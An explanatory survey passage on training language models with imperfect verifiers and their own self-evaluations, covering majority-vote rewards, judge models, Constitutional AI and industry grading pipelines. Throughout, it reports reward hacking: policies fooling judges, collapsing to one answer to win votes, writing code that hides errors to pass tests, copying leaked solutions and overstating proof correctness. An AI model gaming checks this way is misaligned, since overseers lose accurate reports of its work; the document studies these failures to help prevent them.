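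Better checking helps reduce false negatives. One method uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. However, a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers predicts such gains poorly. Another verifier was far more accurate than a standard mathematics checker, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

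The most direct remedy for exploitable errors is to look for them before the policy can exploit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) started with a mathematics checker that accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers because it took the first number it found. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and reading that answer more strictly reduced it to zero. A code checker that looked only at printed output accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Checking the returned value instead reduced this to 26, and hidden tests eliminated the rest. A checker that makes no errors on a fixed list of cases may still fail on other cases that a policy could reach in training.

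Judges are harder to repair. Fine-tuning a judge on responses that had fooled it prevented all eight of the collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search found responses that fooled the fine-tuned judges 9% to 31% of the time. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests because they make similar mistakes. By one estimate, nine leading models together provide about as much information as two independent ones.

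Occasional access to an exact verifier can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty verifier with an exact one. When they used the exact verifier at every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but to prevent the collapse they had to use it at every second step. The models usually kept producing the trigger, but combined it with right answers. A tenth of the steps would still be far too many for a panel of experts that needs an hour per output.

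Random errors therefore mostly slow learning as long as J stays above zero, and false negatives mostly slow it if the policy can avoid them. A KL penalty or a short training run can still make some of the lost progress permanent. False positives redirect learning if the policy can produce them more easily than right answers. Premise 1 can be relaxed for the first two kinds of error but not for these false positives, which a developer cannot rule out by measuring a verifier once before training. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a judge caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

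## Models as judges of their own answers

Exact checks exist for only some tasks, and people don't know the answers to many of the problems they most want solved. Self-evaluation, a model's judgment of the quality or correctness of its own outputs, could let training continue without an answer key. When used as a reward, it has often worked nearly as well as correct answers early in training but failed later.

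### Four kinds of self-evaluation

Suppose a model answers the question "What is 17 × 24?" eight times. It gives the right answer, 408, five times, 398 twice and 418 once. Its developers can get a grade from the model itself in several ways.

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence in an answer, such as "I am 90% sure". The model generates this statement like any other text, so the number may not match how often the model is right.

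Models can judge their own answers using token probabilities, which they compute anyway as they write. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) defines token confidence as the average of −log(probability) over the k most likely next tokens. With k = 2, the score is 2.3 if the top two tokens have probabilities of 98% and 1%, and 0.7 if each has 50%. A high score means the model puts most of its probability on one token. Other measures use the probability of the whole output, or the entropy, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token.

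A majority vote compares the attempts with one another. Here 408 wins, so the five attempts that gave it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The winning answer is called a pseudo-label because it stands in for an answer key. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting discards information about the spread of answers. For example, the winning answer earns the same reward with five votes out of eight as with all eight.

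Finally, developers can prompt the model to reread an attempt, write a critique and end with a verdict or a score. Of the four methods, only this one can easily grade an essay on its content. It also lets the model do further work, such as redoing the multiplication.

A separate judge model has its own weights, so training the policy does not change the judge, though the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's errors. A frozen copy of the starting model falls between a separate judge and a policy that judges itself. It has only the knowledge the policy started with, but training does not change its standards.

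### The generation-verification gap

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song, Zhang and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the improvement obtained by selecting or reweighting a model's outputs by its own judgment of them. If the model is right with probability p, and its check accepts a share a of right answers and b of wrong ones, then keeping only the accepted answers gives

gap = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b) − p

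If a model is right half the time and its check accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers it accepts 40 right and 15 wrong. The accepted answers are right 40/55 = 73% of the time, so the gap between their accuracy and the model's overall accuracy is 23 percentage points. If the check accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero, however strict the check is. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate, selection lowers accuracy.

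The gap can shrink as a model improves, because its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. If the check accepted 60% of wrong answers instead of 30%, and the model were right half the time, only 57% of the accepted answers would be right. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also measure a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room left for it.

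They drew 128 answers per question from models in several families. The gap shrank when a more capable model wrote the answers for the same judge, and grew when a more capable judge assessed the same model's answers. Very small models had almost no gap under most methods of checking answers. Under some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

The gains on school-level mathematics were modest. Three kinds of self-check each added between 2.1 and 2.5 points for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Keeping only answers that passed all three added 3.7 points, so the checks made partly different mistakes. When the models scored answers from 1 to 10, they most often gave a 10.

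### Is judging easier than producing?

Many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are easier to check than to do, and people regularly hire others for work they can assess but could not do themselves.

But judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. Writing a program that halts is easy, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but someone given only the product may find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

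One reply is that a judge doesn't have to accept hard cases. It can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt, or require the two primes. Similarly, a security flaw in software is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. This works if the judge detects that it is unsure, or if someone finds the flaw. But confirming that software has no flaws means considering every place where one could be. The problem is worse in training, where updates reinforce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

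A model can also judge an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results. If it is right half the time and its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, two attempts that agree are right 91% of the time. But if its wrong answers are always the same, two attempts that agree are right only 50% of the time, the same as a single attempt. Whether judging is easier for a model therefore depends partly on whether it repeats its mistakes.

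Tests on real tasks give mixed results. On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found that every size of Qwen model they tested gained less than one point by selecting among its own answers, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that lacks a fact when answering usually lacks it when checking too. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles and gained 17 points by selecting among its own answers. The smaller models gained essentially nothing because they couldn't carry out the check, even though checking a 4-by-4 grid is simple.

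A 2026 pilot, *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, tested the assumption that judging reasoning is easier than producing it. The pilot used Qwen2.5-1.5B, without instruction tuning, and 51 AIME competition problems that the model had failed in all 1,024 attempts. The model was expected to be better at telling valid reasoning from invalid reasoning than at producing valid reasoning. It met none of the success criteria, which were fixed in advance, and the researchers canceled a planned run with a larger model.

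They then tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, found almost no ability to judge in any of them, and proposed a general limit. A reviewer found that the corrupted solutions in this second test still displayed the original final answer. Because the test measured only the probability the model assigned to that answer, it could not show whether the model had detected the bad reasoning. In corrected tests, the models did respond to the content of the reasoning, and instruction tuning made their yes-or-no verdicts five times better at telling good solutions from bad. The original negative result stands, but it covers only one small model on problems far beyond its ability.

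### Sharpening

Where a gap exists, a model can improve its answers without outside feedback. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), Huang, Block and colleagues argue that this is possible because a model can contain knowledge that is hard to reach by ordinary sampling. Training can make this knowledge easier to reach by shifting probability toward the responses that the model itself grades highly, a process they call sharpening. Sharpening creates no new knowledge, so they see no conflict with the basic result in information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source.

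In the simplest version, the grade is the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives to the whole response. Suppose a model begins a proof with algebra 60% of the time and with geometry 40% of the time. After choosing algebra, it divides its probability equally among five different proofs, so each has a 12% chance overall. After choosing geometry, it writes one proof 90% of the time, so that proof has a 36% chance overall. Picking the most likely option at each step leads to algebra and a 12% proof, even though the most likely complete proof uses geometry. The model can easily compute the probability of any given proof, but finding the most likely of all possible responses can be extremely hard.

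With this grade as the reward, the best policy under the usual KL penalty is proportional to

π₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

where π₀ is the starting model and β the penalty coefficient. For β = 0.5, this cubes every probability and then rescales. The geometry proof rises from 36% to 84%. This helps if the geometry proof is correct, but the calculation would be exactly the same if it were wrong.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the responses to which a model assigns the highest probability tend to be right. They drew 50 responses per question and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. Their theory also requires the starting model to have good coverage, though a version with deliberate exploration can avoid this.

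### Training on majority votes

In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues used the vote as a reward and trained models directly on test questions, without the answers. The model wrote 64 responses to each question. They treated the most common answer as correct and trained the model on 32 of the responses with GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, the method improved the model almost as fast as training on the correct test answers.

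At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. This happened because the model's wrong answers were scattered. Suppose the right answer is 12 and eight attempts give 7, 7, 3, 5, 9, 20, 31 and 40. The most common answer, 7, becomes the pseudo-label, so the two attempts that gave it are wrongly rewarded. The other six correctly get zero, so 75% of the rewards are right.

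The 92% accuracy overstates how good the signal was. About 87% of the untrained model's attempts were wrong, so giving every attempt a zero would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing. In the example, GRPO would give each of the two attempts that answered 7 an advantage of +1.73, so the update would favor a wrong answer. When the vote is wrong, any attempt with the right answer also gets a zero. The useful signal came from questions where the vote was right, and the number of such questions could grow as the model improved.

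The method worked best on questions that were already within the model's ability. A smaller Qwen model gained 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest. Llama-3.1-8B gained 15 points on the whole benchmark, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. But in other experiments, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21 points, so part of its 37-point gain from voting may come from habits or memorized problems that almost any training brings out.

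In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tried a similar reward on larger training sets and tested on separate problems. With two of the sets, training on votes reached about the same peak accuracy as training on correct answers. With the third, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy from training on votes rose just as fast at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy from training on correct answers kept improving.

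At the moment of collapse, the vote reward and the distance from the starting model both jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. A policy that always gives the same answer wins every vote, so it earns the highest possible reward. The optimization itself had worked, because the reward measured agreement and training had maximized it.

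### Training on written verdicts

A model that writes a verdict can check the work as well as consider agreement. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown number puzzles, using a frozen copy of the model to judge each solution. They tried four prompts for the judge, and the model being trained learned to fool it under three. Under the most explicit prompt, training went about as well as with a formal checker, and accuracy rose by about 20% over the starting model.

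The researchers used a formal checker to measure how often the judge correctly rejected wrong solutions under each prompt. On a task without one, they would have found it harder to tell the good prompt from the three bad ones, because the judge's reward kept looking good while the true reward fell.

They then had the model write its own practice integrals, solve them and grade the solutions. The model reached 43% on a qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition, which they report as an 8% improvement, and then stopped improving. They suspect that the frozen judge was limiting further progress. On simpler integrals, the judge wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected about 10% each, and the model still improved, as the theory of noisy rewards would predict.

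Another problem is that a judge trained together with the policy can become too lenient. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), Dash, Clavier and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained a model to follow instructions, using the same weights to write each response and to check it against a list of requirements. Because the weights were shared, training could raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, whereas with a fixed judge it could only change the responses. The judge drifted toward marking every requirement as met, and the model's accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps.

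### How the collapse happens

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards based on a model's own votes or probabilities. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on DAPO and varied the learning setup. Performance rose and then fell in nearly every setting, and training collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable ones.

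Each update makes the winning answer more common, whether it is right or wrong. If an update reached the best policy under the KL penalty, it would multiply the odds of the winning answer by exp(1/β). With β = 1, three such updates would raise the answer's share of attempts from 30% to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. Real updates move in the same direction, but only part of the way.

If a wrong answer wins the vote, every correct attempt gets a reward of zero, so correct attempts become rarer and the wrong answer is more likely to win again. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the period in which the right answer loses its majority the "extinction window". *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons for a wrong vote. The answer the model gives most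 often may be wrong, or a wrong answer may get more votes by chance in a small sample. Drawing more attempts helps only with the second. In experiments by He and colleagues, drawing 16 or more attempts per problem made the collapse happen sooner.

This explains why a model becomes confident in wrong answers to particular problems, but not why it gives the same answer to all of them. The size of the training set matters. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps, it stayed stable, but with 512 or more problems it began to exploit the reward.

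Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers. Each problem has its own parameter, and all of them share one more, which could represent a preference for short answers or for a certain number. Updates on a problem move its own parameter only when that problem comes up, but updates on any problem can move the shared one. With more problems, each one settles on its own answer more slowly, and a small shared bias has more time to grow. Collapse occurs when the number of problems exceeds about

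N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F\*/F])

Here δ is the size of the initial shared bias, and λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem. F is the average push toward the leading answer. If that answer has probability p and each vote uses three attempts, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1). F is highest when p is about 79%, where its value, F\*, is about 0.096.

Suppose δ is 0.01 and λ is 0.1. The limit is about 900 problems if the leading answer to each problem starts at 62%, and about 8,000 if it starts at 73%. Above 79%, a small shared bias shrinks and the simplified model never collapses, however many problems there are. This fits He and colleagues' finding that less certain starting models do worse.

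Ding also trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. But the theory's predictions for that network were poorly calibrated because training changed how problems influenced one another. The formula explains why larger training sets are dangerous, but developers can't use it to work out how many problems are safe.

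Once the model gives the same answer in every attempt, every advantage is zero, so GRPO cannot undo the damage.

Rewarding a model for high-probability outputs tends to make them very short, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole. Rewarding low entropy can instead lead the model to pad its outputs with repeated, predictable tokens. An extended version of *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that a reward called self-certainty, which measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform, stayed stable for every number of attempts tested but brought little improvement.

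### A few outside checks

If wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse, removing them should prevent it. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), Wang, Lu and colleagues tested this by using an answer key to leave out every question where the vote was wrong. Training stayed stable. When they included all the votes, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell steadily before accuracy dropped sharply.

A developer with a complete answer key would not need the votes, so Wang and colleagues asked which questions are most worth labeling when the budget covers only 20% of them. They measured how much the correct answer would change the advantages. By this measure, labels are most valuable when the right answer appears among the attempts but loses the vote. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, but three others agree on a wrong answer. The correct label raises the advantage of each right attempt from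 −0.77 to +1.73. If all eight attempts are wrong, the correct label only removes a misleading update, because there is no right attempt to reinforce.

Their method, CARE, trains a small network to predict which votes are reliable. It keeps the reliable votes, requests correct labels for the most valuable of the remaining questions and discards the rest. These are the average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks:

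| Reward used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Correct labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, with correct labels for 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Correct labels for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labeling a random 20% of the questions hardly helped because the other 80% still had many wrong votes. Training on the labeled questions alone worked better than also training on the voted ones.

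Another experiment shows that unchecked votes can add little to training. In *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), training on 1,000 labeled problems alone gave an average accuracy of about 39.4%, and simply adding 3,000 unlabeled problems raised it by only 0.6 points. The paper's own method reached 42.6% with the same problems. It uses an unlabeled problem only if agreement on its answer changes during training in much the same way as accuracy on the labeled problems. The best method without any labels reached 38.3% on 45,000 problems.

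An outside check can come from software instead of a person. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to correct votes in which a popular answer is false. Dash and colleagues reduced the judge's drift toward "yes" by continuing to train it on examples with known verdicts and by penalizing it for approving everything. A small labeled test set is enough to show when accuracy has peaked, so developers can stop training before the collapse.

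The model also must not have access to the outside check. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), agents repeatedly revised both their strategies and the tests for those strategies. Weaker agents often found a useful strategy and then spoiled it, while still passing their own easy tests. Requiring the tests to become stricter did not reliably fix this. The paper recommends deciding which revisions to keep with a signal that the agent cannot write, see or directly optimize.

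### New information or stronger preferences

Training a model on its own grades mostly strengthens its existing preferences. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using its own certainty as the reward. In 22 cases, training did not change whether the model's preferred answer was right. It only made the model more certain of that answer. Song and colleagues found that the gain from having a model select among its own answers fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, for models of every size they tested. The models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many. Without any check, outputs also become repetitive. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports that a measure of similarity between outputs rose from 0.32 to 0.64.

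Training sometimes does more than make a model give its original majority answers more often. After training, Zuo and colleagues' smaller Qwen model was more accurate in a single attempt than the starting model had been by majority vote. On one benchmark, the difference was over 20 points. In a study by He and colleagues, training on 32 problems improved performance on new problems, although nearly all the votes on the training problems were wrong. Correct labels cannot have produced these gains. Training may have strengthened general habits, such as completing a calculation or using the expected format, that also helped on other problems.

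Self-evaluation can add more when checking an answer involves new computation. When He and colleagues had models verify their own Countdown solutions, the policy at first learned to produce wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, and the accuracy of the rewards dropped around step 200. That accuracy then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The rules of arithmetic determine whether a solution is right, but the model may not have worked this out when it wrote the solution. Checking can produce that result for use in training. It cannot supply a fact that the model never learned and cannot derive, which is why the trivia gap was close to zero.

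Self-evaluation can also help developers decide which model to train. A study by He and colleagues measured how many steps each of seven models could train on its own votes before fewer than 1% of its rewards were accurate. OLMo-2 7B lasted 34 steps and Qwen3-8B lasted 383. Later training on correct answers raised their AIME 2024 scores by 0.4 and 17.1 points, respectively. Models whose confidence is a better guide to correctness can train longer on their own votes, and in this comparison they also gained more from training on correct answers.

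## Self-evaluation in the development of new models

Training a model only on its own grades tends to end in collapse, so developers seldom rely on those grades alone. Throughout the development of a new model, they use models' judgment to filter training data, write tasks and tests, score outputs, check answers in use and rate the finished model. Most of these uses combine the model's judgment with some outside check, and their reliability depends largely on how much of the work that check covers.

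### Written principles instead of human labels

An early and influential method is Constitutional AI (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which Anthropic used to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmful outputs. The only human input on harm was 16 short principles and a few examples of how to apply them.

In the first stage, a model already trained to be helpful answered prompts written to provoke harmful responses, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The developers then showed it a randomly chosen principle and asked it to criticize its answer and rewrite it. They did this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, rewriting without a critique worked about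 as well.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt, and a feedback model chooses between them based on one of the principles. The probabilities it gives to the two responses become a training label. The researchers fitted a preference model to about 183,000 of these labels, mixed with about 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward.

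When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the trained assistant gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, lowering a label from 99% to 60% reduces the lead it implies in the preference model's score from 4.6 points to 0.4. The limit therefore kept the feedback model's choices but removed most of the confidence attached to them.

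Crowdworkers judged the new assistant significantly more harmless than models trained on human labels. The comparison favored the new method somewhat, because workers had instructions to prefer responses that explained a refusal over evasive ones. The workers who provided the older labels had simply chosen the more harmless response, which often rewarded evasion. With too much training, the new assistant became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for."

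Anthropic still trains Claude with a constitution. According to *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Claude uses the current constitution to generate training data for later Claude models, including rankings of possible responses.

### Choosing data and writing tasks

Models also select the examples that other models learn from. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes how the company taught a model to use software tools. The team collected more than 3,000 real tools and used models to generate over 20,000 more. Models also wrote tasks for these tools, each with a rubric (a list of criteria for success), and simulated users while an agent attempted the tasks. A judge model compared each attempt with the rubric, and the team trained only on attempts that met the criteria. For programming, it also ran real code against tests.

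If such a judge accepts a bad attempt, the new model learns to copy it. If the judge rejects a good attempt, the training data only loses one example. But a judge that regularly rejects one style of solution can remove that style from the data entirely, and the new model may then produce it too rarely for reinforcement learning to find.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that come with checks, and models write many of these as well. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an October report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes this in detail. Some of its programming tasks come from past changes to public software. Where people had not described a change well enough, a language model wrote a task description from the finished code and was told not to give away the solution. For tasks based on employees' requests, agents also wrote the tests.

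Xiaomi then checks whether the tests match the description. A coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent works out what a correct solution requires, reads the attempts and compares its verdicts with the test results. The tests may be too weak if they pass an attempt that looks wrong, or too strict if they fail one that looks right. Xiaomi also reruns tests eight times to catch any whose result varies by chance.

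Xiaomi prefers rule-based grading to a model judge where a rule is good enough. In some of its security tasks, the model has to trigger a particular known bug. Model judges gave different verdicts on the same attempt, so a program instead compares the type and location of the crash with those of a recorded crash.

### Grading outputs during training

During reinforcement learning, Kimi K2 judged its own responses to creative writing tasks and open-ended questions. A critic version of the model compared responses in pairs, using several sets of rubrics. The core rubrics covered clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. To prevent reward hacking, two other rules banned responses from opening with praise for the user or explaining why they were good. People also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

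The critic first learned to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating it on the policy's responses to tasks with checkable answers. Moonshot hopes that a critic that gets better at recognizing correct mathematics will also get better at judging essays. This is a form of premise 4, since it assumes that a skill carries over from checkable tasks to others. An answer key can correct a critic that accepted a wrong sum, but it contains no information about whether an essay is dull. Measuring how much of the skill carries over would require human judgments of essays.

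*Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that this reward may sometimes make the model sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics penalize phrases such as "this may not be accurate" and favor a single clear answer. This bias comes from the rubrics themselves, so it can occur even when the critic applies them correctly.

Xiaomi's graders depend more directly on outside checks. For office tasks, programs verify fixed properties such as database entries, while a model grades the more open-ended content. That model is a frozen copy of MiMo-V2.6 taken after supervised fine-tuning, the same checkpoint from which the policy starts.

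For programming tasks that the model usually solves, a grader scores both the program and the way the agent worked. The reward is

R = test result × solution score × behavior score

where the test result is 1 or 0. A program that passes and gets scores of 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.4, and a program that fails earns nothing, however much the grader likes it. If all attempts pass, the scores can still differ, so the group still provides a learning signal.

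For most other programming tasks, a grader ranks the passing attempts, and training moves some of the advantage from the worse ones to the better ones. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. Xiaomi doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each passing attempt starts with an advantage of +0.75. If the grader assigns them quality factors of 1 and 0.5, the new advantages are +1.0 and +0.5, while the six failures stay at −0.25. A biased grader can change which passing program training reinforces most, but it can't give a failing one a positive advantage.

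Xiaomi compared two runs of its smaller model, one with this ranking and one without. Without it, the agent's attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve. Audits also found more workarounds written only to get past tests, such as code that hides errors. With the ranking, the pass rate kept rising through step 52, and the code changes were smaller and more precise.

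The grader can also set an attempt's reward to zero if it confirms that the agent copied a leaked solution. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final runs, but that figure excludes any cheating the grader missed. Xiaomi's description of the graders omits their error rates. OpenAI and Anthropic have published less about the graders they use in training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reward in their training comes from models' judgment.

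### A prover that grades itself

DeepSeekMath-V2 writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which neither an answer key nor Lean can grade directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built a grader for these proofs. The team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete, rigorous proof scores 1, a sound one with minor gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0.

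DeepSeek first trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict the expert's score. If the expert gave s and the verifier gives s′, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|. A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score therefore earns full reward even if it invents the flaws. To prevent this, experts also scored the verifier's critiques, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average rating of its critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting proof scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier supplied these ratings, so part of the gain could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

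Next, DeepSeek trained a prover with the verifier's score as the reward. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same output, the prover tended to call its proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore rewarded honest self-assessment too:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is 1 − |s′ − s| times the meta-verification rating, where s is now the verifier's score and s′ the prover's own. If the output has the right format and the rating is perfect, the rewards are:

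| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover whose proof is flawed earns more reward if it admits the flaws, and more still if it fixes them before it finishes. But its self-evaluation is judged against the verifier's score, so if the prover reports a fatal flaw that the verifier overlooks, its reward is 0.76 instead of 1.

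The loop then repeats. The prover starts from the verifier's weights, and DeepSeek uses its new proofs, which include flaws that the verifier tends to miss, to train a better verifier. To label these proofs, the verifier analyzes each one many times, and the meta-verifier checks any flaws it reports. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a valid flaw, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and according to Shao and colleagues, quality checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

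For the hardest problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It then revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passes all 64 analyses. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. For problems it did not fully solve, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs.

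These scores are good evidence that a learned verifier can train a strong prover, because people outside the training loop checked the proofs. DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to score well with it.

### Training a model to check its answers

An answer key available during training can be used to train a model to judge solutions as well as produce them. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called RISE. A Qwen model solves mathematics problems, and a rule-based checker scores each answer. The model then scores some of its own solutions and earns a reward if its score matches the checker's. Both tasks contribute to the same PPO update.

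The table compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with one trained only to solve problems:

| Benchmark | Solved, trained only to solve | Own solutions judged correctly | Solved, RISE | Own solutions judged correctly, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.5% | 75.9% | 74.8% | 83.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 51.3% | 56.5% | 55.9% | 72.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7% | 41.6% | 36.7% | 65.9% |
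| Minerva | 34.2% | 37.3% | 34.6% | 48.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.1% | 21.7% | 12.5% | 75.0% |

The two columns are close on every benchmark for the model trained only to solve. A judge that approved every solution would produce almost the same pattern, since it would be right exactly as often as the solutions were. Ordinary RLVR evidently had not trained this model to detect its mistakes.

RISE improved self-evaluation a lot, but the gain on hard problems is as large as it is partly because the model rarely solves them. On AIME, a judge that rejected every answer could be right up to 87.5% of the time, compared with 75.0% for RISE. On Minerva, it could be right up to 65.4% of the time, compared with 48.6% for RISE. The results on MATH500 and AMC are more convincing because RISE does better there than either approving everything or rejecting everything.

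Learning to judge solutions improved problem-solving only slightly, by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points on average across three model sizes. It helped more when the model made several attempts. With eight attempts per problem and votes weighted by the model's own scores, the 7-billion-parameter RISE model averaged 49.8%, against 48.3% for the one trained only to solve. When Liu and colleagues had the model practice judging stored solutions from another model instead of its own, it solved about as many problems but judged its own work much less accurately.

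Writing an assessment of every solution takes extra computing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, avoid most of this by reading the model's verdict from a single probability. After the model finishes a solution, they look at the probability it gives to a token that it never normally uses. Training adjusts this probability until

βᵥ · log( probability now / probability in the starting model )

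matches the checker's reward, where βᵥ is a scaling constant. Suppose βᵥ is 0.1 and the token's starting probability is e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion. A correct solution should then raise it to e⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000. The model still almost never writes the token, but its probability works as a score and costs at most one extra step of computation.

Programming offers a further outside check, because a model can run its code while it works. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write programs and tests in alternating turns, with feedback from running them. Training used three turns, but the trained model could keep improving its programs for more than 20 turns on LiveCodeBench. Running a test shows what a program does, but the model still has to decide what the program should do, so a model that misunderstands the task can write a wrong program and a test that the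 program passes.

### Rating finished models and research progress

Developers also use language models to measure the results of training. Kimi K2 won 85.0% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark where a language model is the judge. It ranked fifth on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 blind votes by people. The Arena ranking doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, although people can also prefer a confident answer to a correct one.

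Anthropic has applied this kind of rating to its own research. In September 2026 it announced that Claude "leads" about 26% of its AI research and development work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. To calculate the figure, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Claude investigated how people and models had carried them out, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is one level below full autonomy, which no task reached. The figure for February was under 1%.

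More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher, so at least 64% was one level below "leads". If the evaluator rated a tenth of that work one level too low, the true share at "leads" would be about 32%. A similar error in the other direction would lower the share. The rise since February is more reliable than the share itself, because a constant bias would affect both months. The scale measures who does the work, which is little evidence of whether the work is good.

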